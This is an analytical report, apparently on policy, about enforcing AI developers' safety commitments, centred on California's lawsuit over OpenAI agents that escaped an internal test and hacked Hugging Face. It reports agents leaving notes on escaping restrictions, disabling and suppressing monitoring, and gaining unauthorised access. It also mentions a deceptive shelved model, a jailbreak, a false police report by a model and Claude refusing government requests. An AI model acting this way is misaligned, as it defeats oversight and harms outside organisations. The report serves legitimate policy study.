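OpenAI did not have to stop testing, because the letter was not a court order. The letter's factual basis was also thin, since the attorneys general relied on public reports. The Reuters story they cited described two warning signs from before the attack: an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding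 Transparency From OpenAI* inaccurately states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, when the agents had escaped from an internal test.

The letter treated the attack as a failure to control a dangerous product and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a published commitment.

By early September, California attorney general Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

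On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Law360 headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that other authorities had already subpoenaed the company. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident.

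California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days later, on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as its two main defendants OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees it.

### What California says OpenAI promised and did

California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. According to the state, OpenAI said these safeguards included testing environments strong enough to stop its models from breaking out and causing damage, as well as robust monitoring of the models. The state also says OpenAI described its experimental tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen.

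But the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If that is true, OpenAI departed from a published safety commitment as well as misleading the public.

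California's complaint covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI told it that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", but nobody has confirmed that each of these losses of control involved a cyberattack.

The incidents the state describes include unauthorised access to software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases. In June, for example, a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The agents also gained administrator-level access to important systems inside OpenAI.

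The Australian case helps the state prove that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it is weaker evidence that the company knowingly took the risk. California says that OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have taken warning from an incident nobody had noticed. To show that OpenAI knew of the risk, the state needs evidence of what its staff saw before July, such as the notes and disconnected monitoring that Reuters reported.

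California also has to produce the original assurances with their dates. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its test environments were secure when it said so, but a misleading statement can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if it was sincere. A factual claim that OpenAI already had strong monitoring would be much easier to prove false than a prediction that it would build it.

Bonta also cites two disclosures that OpenAI made after the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both disclosures support the state's account of the danger, but they support the deception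 claim less, because in them OpenAI was telling the public about weaknesses in its own monitoring.

The state separately accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. That issue had already become public when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

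The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, so the company must have told the state something useful. But investigators cannot tell from a total alone how serious the incidents were or whether they had a common cause.

### The two claims and what the state wants

California's first claim is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The allegation about unauthorised entry does not depend on any promise, so the state could still argue that the intrusions were unlawful or unfair if a court found OpenAI's assurances too vague to be deceptive.

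The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct harmful to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. OpenAI's promises are not essential to this claim either, so a developer that had never published a framework could face it.

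The nuisance claim may be harder to win. The agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations, but most Californians have so far faced only a risk. The state has to persuade a court that this risk is serious enough, and that it comes from OpenAI's unsafe methods rather than simply from the existence of powerful AI.

California wants an injunction, a court order that would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be difficult to calculate, because an experimental model that is not for sale earns nothing directly.

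In addition, California is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counts | Number | Penalty for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control the state says OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action in the attack on Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
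| Each person who received a misleading assurance | 1 million, for illustration | $5 billion |

The first method would produce less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The third would produce a sum that could matter even to OpenAI, but the state would first have to prove that the statements were misleading and that so many people had received them.

### Why California did not sue under SB 53

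The caption of the complaint lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, which obliges OpenAI to follow its own framework. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. None of the main press reports on the lawsuit mentions this argument.

One reason is the gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the hacking incident fell below the law's threshold, so the state could not easily accuse OpenAI of failing to report it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor's 2024 veto of his broader bill was a mistake.

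That gap does not explain why California left out the duty to follow the framework, since the state alleges that OpenAI failed to provide the monitoring the framework describes. Bonta may have wanted to avoid an argument about what the framework means. OpenAI has already called part of the framework ambiguous and could spend months defending its own reading of the rest.

A prosecutor who wants to change how OpenAI tests its models has other strong reasons to prefer the Unfair Competition Law to SB 53. The older law covers misleading statements about ordinary security, while the ban in SB 53 is narrower and comes with a good-faith defence. The older law also gives the state a clear route to an injunction, which the penalty section of SB 53 does not.

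Because of this choice, the case may not show how SB 53 works. Even if California wins, the court may never decide whether OpenAI departed from its framework or what the penalty should be, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would remain unresolved.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

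The problem extends beyond OpenAI, as the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta showed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. According to Johnson, groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

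The argument that other developers have the same problem is stronger as a point about fairness than as a legal defense, because a deception claim depends on what OpenAI itself told the public. If rivals gave similar assurances and had similar failures, California has grounds to investigate them too. The argument may help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, where it could say that nobody yet knows a reliable way to contain such models. But that is risky, because a judge might conclude that nobody should be testing them in this way.

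By early December 2026, no court had ruled on any of California's allegations. Some of the underlying facts come from OpenAI itself:

| Allegation | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI has admitted it |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account, as the state reports it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state says OpenAI told it so |
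| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and test security | No court has tested it |
| OpenAI did not provide the monitoring described in its framework | No court has tested it |
| The attack was foreseeable and resulted from a culture of putting growth first | No court has tested it |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | No court has tested it; OpenAI says it cooperated |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | No court has tested it |

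### Florida's case and the advocacy groups' case

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before the company disclosed the attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called this the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorney general accuses the company and Altman of ignoring internal and external warnings and putting a harmful product, ChatGPT, on the market "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The alleged harms include self-harm, violence, addiction and the collection of children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

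The Florida complaint is more than 80 pages long and has ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026). The counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. By November, at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

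Florida's theory of deception is simpler than California's. The people who heard the assurances also used ChatGPT, and the state says they were harmed. In the California case, Hugging Face suffered the attack, but OpenAI allegedly deceived its customers and the general public. California therefore has to explain how a false impression of OpenAI's internal testing affected people who may only have wanted to use a chatbot.

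Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November, apparently a few days before California filed its suit. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Like California, they used the Unfair Competition Law, but their argument depends little on whether a company broke a safety promise. They say that developers cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

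The groups use the companies' own warnings as evidence. They quote Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. They also list incidents at more than one company, including one in which an Anthropic model made a false report to the Philadelphia police.

| | Florida | Advocacy groups | California |
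|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Five developers | OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation |
| Main accusation | ChatGPT harms users who were told it was safe | Developers are building systems they cannot control | OpenAI tested dangerous models without the protections it had described |
| Role of safety promises | Central to the deception claims | Minor | Central to one part of the case |
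| Money sought | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and profits | None | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and profits |
| Change in conduct sought | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The advocacy groups avoid the complaint that only OpenAI is being punished, but they face a legal obstacle that the state does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge, so a general danger to humanity is not enough.

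Their case could also discourage candour. Opponents can use a company's warnings of catastrophe as evidence, and prosecutors can try to disprove its claims that its models are safe, so developers' lawyers may advise them to say less about both. The best protection against the deception claims is a modest, accurate description of the safeguards and their weaknesses, but accuracy alone would not answer the groups' charge that the technology is too dangerous to build.

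### What OpenAI promised when it restructured

California had another reason to take an interest in OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board on 5 September 2025 with concerns about how the company's products affected users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

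The two attorneys general cleared the plan that October after OpenAI accepted conditions. The Safety and Security Committee would remain part of the non-profit and oversee the safety of OpenAI's models. It could stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The directors of the business would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security.

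These undertakings are stronger than a safety framework in that OpenAI cannot change an agreement with California by itself, whereas it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes. They are weaker in that they mostly determine who makes decisions, with little detail on which safeguards a model needs. A committee could review every model, approve a badly designed test and still comply with the agreement.

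A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Attorney General Bonta to reopen the agreement and evaluate whether the foundation's structure, and its adherence to its commitments, provide enough independent oversight. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a member of the coalition, accused OpenAI of "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status" in a press release from the Economic Security Project. Her accusation mainly concerns control of charitable assets and does not establish that OpenAI broke a specific safety commitment.

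The Hugging Face attack raises the more direct question of what the committee knew about the tests. If it had reviewed the unreleased model and its testing environment, its review failed to prevent the attack. If it had not, OpenAI might answer that the duty to review a model arises before release and that this model was still in development. Putting growth ahead of safety, as the state alleges OpenAI did, would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters. However, neither of California's two claims is for breach of the restructuring agreement.

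Bonta is also in an awkward position, because he approved the arrangement a year before he sued. But he named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so the body responsible for overseeing safety must at least answer for what happened.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said it was putting stronger controls on its agents, testing them in more isolated environments and spending significantly more on the ability to intervene quickly when they misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri said the company had notified affected organisations, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

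OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and on 25 September it announced a second pause, this time for training its most capable models. California says the second pause ended on 1 October, after six days. OpenAI later said it had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage, but that is hard to assess without knowing how much work it had delayed. Within days of restarting, OpenAI reported that agents could disable monitoring, so the pause was evidently too short to settle every question about oversight.

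Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

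The shelved release is better evidence of restraint than the six-day pause, because OpenAI could have sold the model but decided its behaviour was not good enough. OpenAI's loss was still limited, since a successor was available within weeks.

It is hard to know how much credit the states deserve for the second pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Both came after Bonta opened his investigation, but OpenAI had already stopped some training in August and had its own reasons to prevent another attack. It was also under scrutiny from rivals, customers and its own staff.

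Several of these changes resemble what California is asking the court to order, so OpenAI could argue that an injunction is unnecessary. The state would presumably answer that OpenAI had promised monitoring and secure testing before. If the court orders the same measures, OpenAI will no longer be able to relax them by revising a company document, and a judge can punish it for not complying.

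## How national governments and legislators respond

National governments and legislators have mostly responded to departures from safety commitments with letters and new voluntary agreements, while American states have taken OpenAI to court. The US government also used its legal powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In one case it penalised the company for keeping limits it had published, and neither case was a response to a broken promise.

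| Date | Measure | What prompted it | Response to a departure? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Letter from five US senators to OpenAI | Doubts about OpenAI's safety work, including its pledge of computing power | Yes, in part | None |
| August 2025 | Letter from 63 British legislators to Google DeepMind | The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | None |
| March 2026 | White House recommendation to override state AI laws | State regulation | No | None unless Congress acts |
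| March 2026 | Exclusion of Anthropic from defence work | Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use | No, Anthropic kept its limits | Yes |
| June 2026 | Executive order on early access to models | The hacking abilities of new models | No | Binds agencies, not developers |
| June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A reported way around one model's safeguards | No | Yes |
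| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Break-ins by AI agents and public concern | Only indirectly | None |

### The British letter on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a letter on 29 August 2025, sixty-three British legislators accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their members of Parliament to ask them to sign. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists as signatories 14 members of the House of Commons (about 2% of that chamber), 22 peers and bishops, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

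The legislators asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to give a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models. These two changes would have closed the gaps in the commitments that made this case hard to judge. The legislators also asked Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and to give the dates of their tests.

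Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, whose involvement Google had earlier declined to confirm. Google gave TIME the same statement, but added that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it to the public.

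Giving outside evaluators access only after release does not clearly breach the Seoul text, under which companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But it weakens Google's reply, because a test that starts after the release cannot inform the decision to release. In its statement, Google also did not accept the proposed definition or offer a timetable.

The letter contained no requests to the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Ministers could not have fined Google but could have criticised it publicly, though Nolan mentions no such criticism. The government may have been reluctant to quarrel with Google because its institute needs developers' permission to test their models.

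Meta and OpenAI were also disclosing less. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. The legislators wrote only to Google, about a case that campaigners had chosen and documented for them.

### Letters and bills in the US Congress

In July 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Altman replied on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

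The original promise covered only research on controlling superhuman AI, while Altman's version could include any work the company called safety. His post also gave no figures, so the pledge remained as hard to check as before.

More recently, members of Congress have proposed laws to replace the voluntary system. Representative Lori Trahan wants the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, according to Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Under her proposal, the government would accredit private organisations to work inside the companies and alert federal and state enforcers when a company failed to comply. This would provide an independent check, which California's SB 53 lacks.

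The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of serious incidents (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Illinois legislators have already passed a bill requiring outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety commitments, which Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the country.

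### Overriding state laws and asking for early access

The White House made its March 2026 recommendation in response to state regulation, not to the conduct of any developer. The recommendation would work against laws like the one in Illinois. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, California would lose its power to fine a company for departing from its framework, and no federal agency would have that power.

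There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies develop frontier models for a national market and that national security risks are plainly a federal responsibility. He made this case in support of Trahan's call for Congress to act, and it is a much stronger argument for replacing state rules with federal ones than for removing them without a replacement.

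President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addressed models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he worried that the order would be too burdensome. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

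The order does not address whether developers keep their own promises. It told agencies to design the detailed framework for early access within 60 days. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still secret in mid-October. Watchdog groups therefore cannot check whether a company is following it, and if a developer agreed to give the government 30 days of access but gave only five, no one else would know.

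### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

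Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same and that defenders routinely used such abilities. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

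The government was responding to a reported safeguard failure. It did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety policy, and a successful jailbreak is not by itself a breach, because the company had never promised that its safeguards would stop every attack.

The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these new safety commitments in private, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic keeps them.

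*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI avoided a similar order by complying. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary system of approval. The two episodes support that view, because a developer that has seen a competitor's best model become unavailable within hours will find it hard to refuse the next request.

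The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, produce written evidence of broad harm before it acts, and let emergency orders expire after thirty days. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information about their models if disclosures can lead to enforcement. That could make departures from safety commitments harder to detect.

### The September accord

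Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other developers reported similar incidents. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessment and a board committee. The controls are also meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

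That last clause plainly addresses the summer's break-ins, so the accord is a response to safety failures and, in OpenAI's case, to conduct that California says contradicted the company's public assurances. But it contains no accusation that any company broke a promise. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had already accepted the White House commitments of 2023, and none of the accord's four points covers whether they had kept them.

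Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the accord as an attempt to show that the government was listening without giving up its opposition to regulation. The midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week earlier, three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

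Senator Warner, who had signed the 2024 letter to OpenAI, criticised the reliance on self-regulation. He asked Congress to require testing and incident reports, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026). In the White House accord, the companies accept that it may eventually make sense to turn some of its measures into law. The 2023 commitments were also supposed to lead to regulation, but three years later the federal government was again asking companies to sign commitments.

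### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took its strongest action against Anthropic, which had refused to relax its published limits. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models in classified systems. In early 2026 the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

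Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide how the military conducts lawful operations. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, later said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would exclude much of what defence contractors do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

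On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had normally kept this label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the military, which was worth far more than its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon has a serious argument about democratic control, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. However, it could have acted on that argument by buying from another company.

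### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he feared the company would sabotage it.

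On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, and also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

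The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin read the first law as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court held that the second law, on federal purchasing, requires only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk. The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, and the appeals court majority that it was rejecting a supplier that refused an essential contract term.

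The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for any developer that wants its limits to be credible. The majority considered Claude a risk because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A company that put the same limits in its terms of use but did nothing to make the model follow them would have given the Pentagon less reason to worry. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

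### What the limits cost Anthropic

OpenAI agreed to take on classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Having another supplier made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude, and used it in operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived the same exclusion, and would have had more reason to drop its limits.

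On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, despite the judgment in California.

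## Normalisation of deviance and the ideas it is confused with

The normalisation of deviance is the best-known account of how people come to tolerate departures from a safety standard. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed it to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. She studied an organisation judging its own work, so applying her theory to outsiders who judge AI developers takes some care.

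### Why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On that cold morning a seal failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of a booster.

NASA had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had overridden their engineers and broken rules about reporting problems to their superiors. Most people took this to mean that the managers had knowingly risked lives.

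Vaughan at first believed this too. She recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that she chose the case as an example of misconduct and examined the three most controversial rule violations in depth. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that NASA's rules had allowed all three. She started again, and reconstructed almost a decade of decisions about the boosters from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

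She found that the same five steps had occurred again and again:

1. After a flight, engineers found damage that they had not predicted, a signal of potential danger.
2. They officially acknowledged the danger.
3. They analysed the damage, ran tests and often made a repair or a change.
4. They officially classified the remaining risk as acceptable.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When a flight returned safely, the damage engineers had just accepted became the standard for judging the next case. As an invented example, suppose engineers expect no erosion, find 1 millimetre, show that the seal still holds and accept it. Erosion of 1.5 millimetres is then only half a millimetre more than they have already approved. After three more half-millimetre increases, they are flying with 3 millimetres, which they would have rejected at the start, although no single decision changed much.

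The O-ring damage did not look alarming, because the shuttle was a new, reusable design and engineers expected to repair something after every flight. Most flights had no O-ring damage. When it occurred, engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it, for example by using a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Several flights without damage would follow, which suggested that the fix had worked. Later, when damage became frequent, it seemed routine.

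Production pressure helped keep the cycle going. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that commercial satellite launches would largely pay for it, which required many flights a year. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that this pressure affected engineers as well as managers, because both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. The engineers knew that the boosters were working but did not fully understand why, and finding out would have meant stopping flights for a long time. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, where "we were just eroding O-rings", because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive rocket at sea.

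NASA stopped flying when it saw a clear threat. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives the example of a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Schedule pressure mattered most when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, so it did not simply override safety.

Vaughan's third factor is "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from understanding what others are doing. People at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but senior officials depended on the booster engineers to tell them how serious it was. Before each launch, the engineers defended their analysis in a four-level review. At the lowest level, they argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had disappeared.

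### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. Engineers at the booster contractor recommended against launching.

The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry so that a decision could be reached before expensive launch preparations began at midnight. NASA managers found errors in them that contradicted the engineers' argument, and criticised the analysis unusually harshly. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit of 53°F became only a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

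The contractor's staff then muted the line to talk among themselves. Their managers overruled the engineers and came back with a recommendation to launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected the launch to be stopped.

After the accident, two of the commission's investigators used data the engineers already had to compare temperature with booster damage for every launch, and found a clear correlation. Nobody made that comparison on the night, and all but one of the contractor's engineers ended the call expecting more damage rather than a catastrophe.

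### Following the rules into disaster

Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, because the people who approved it had followed NASA's procedures as they understood them. She said in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation.

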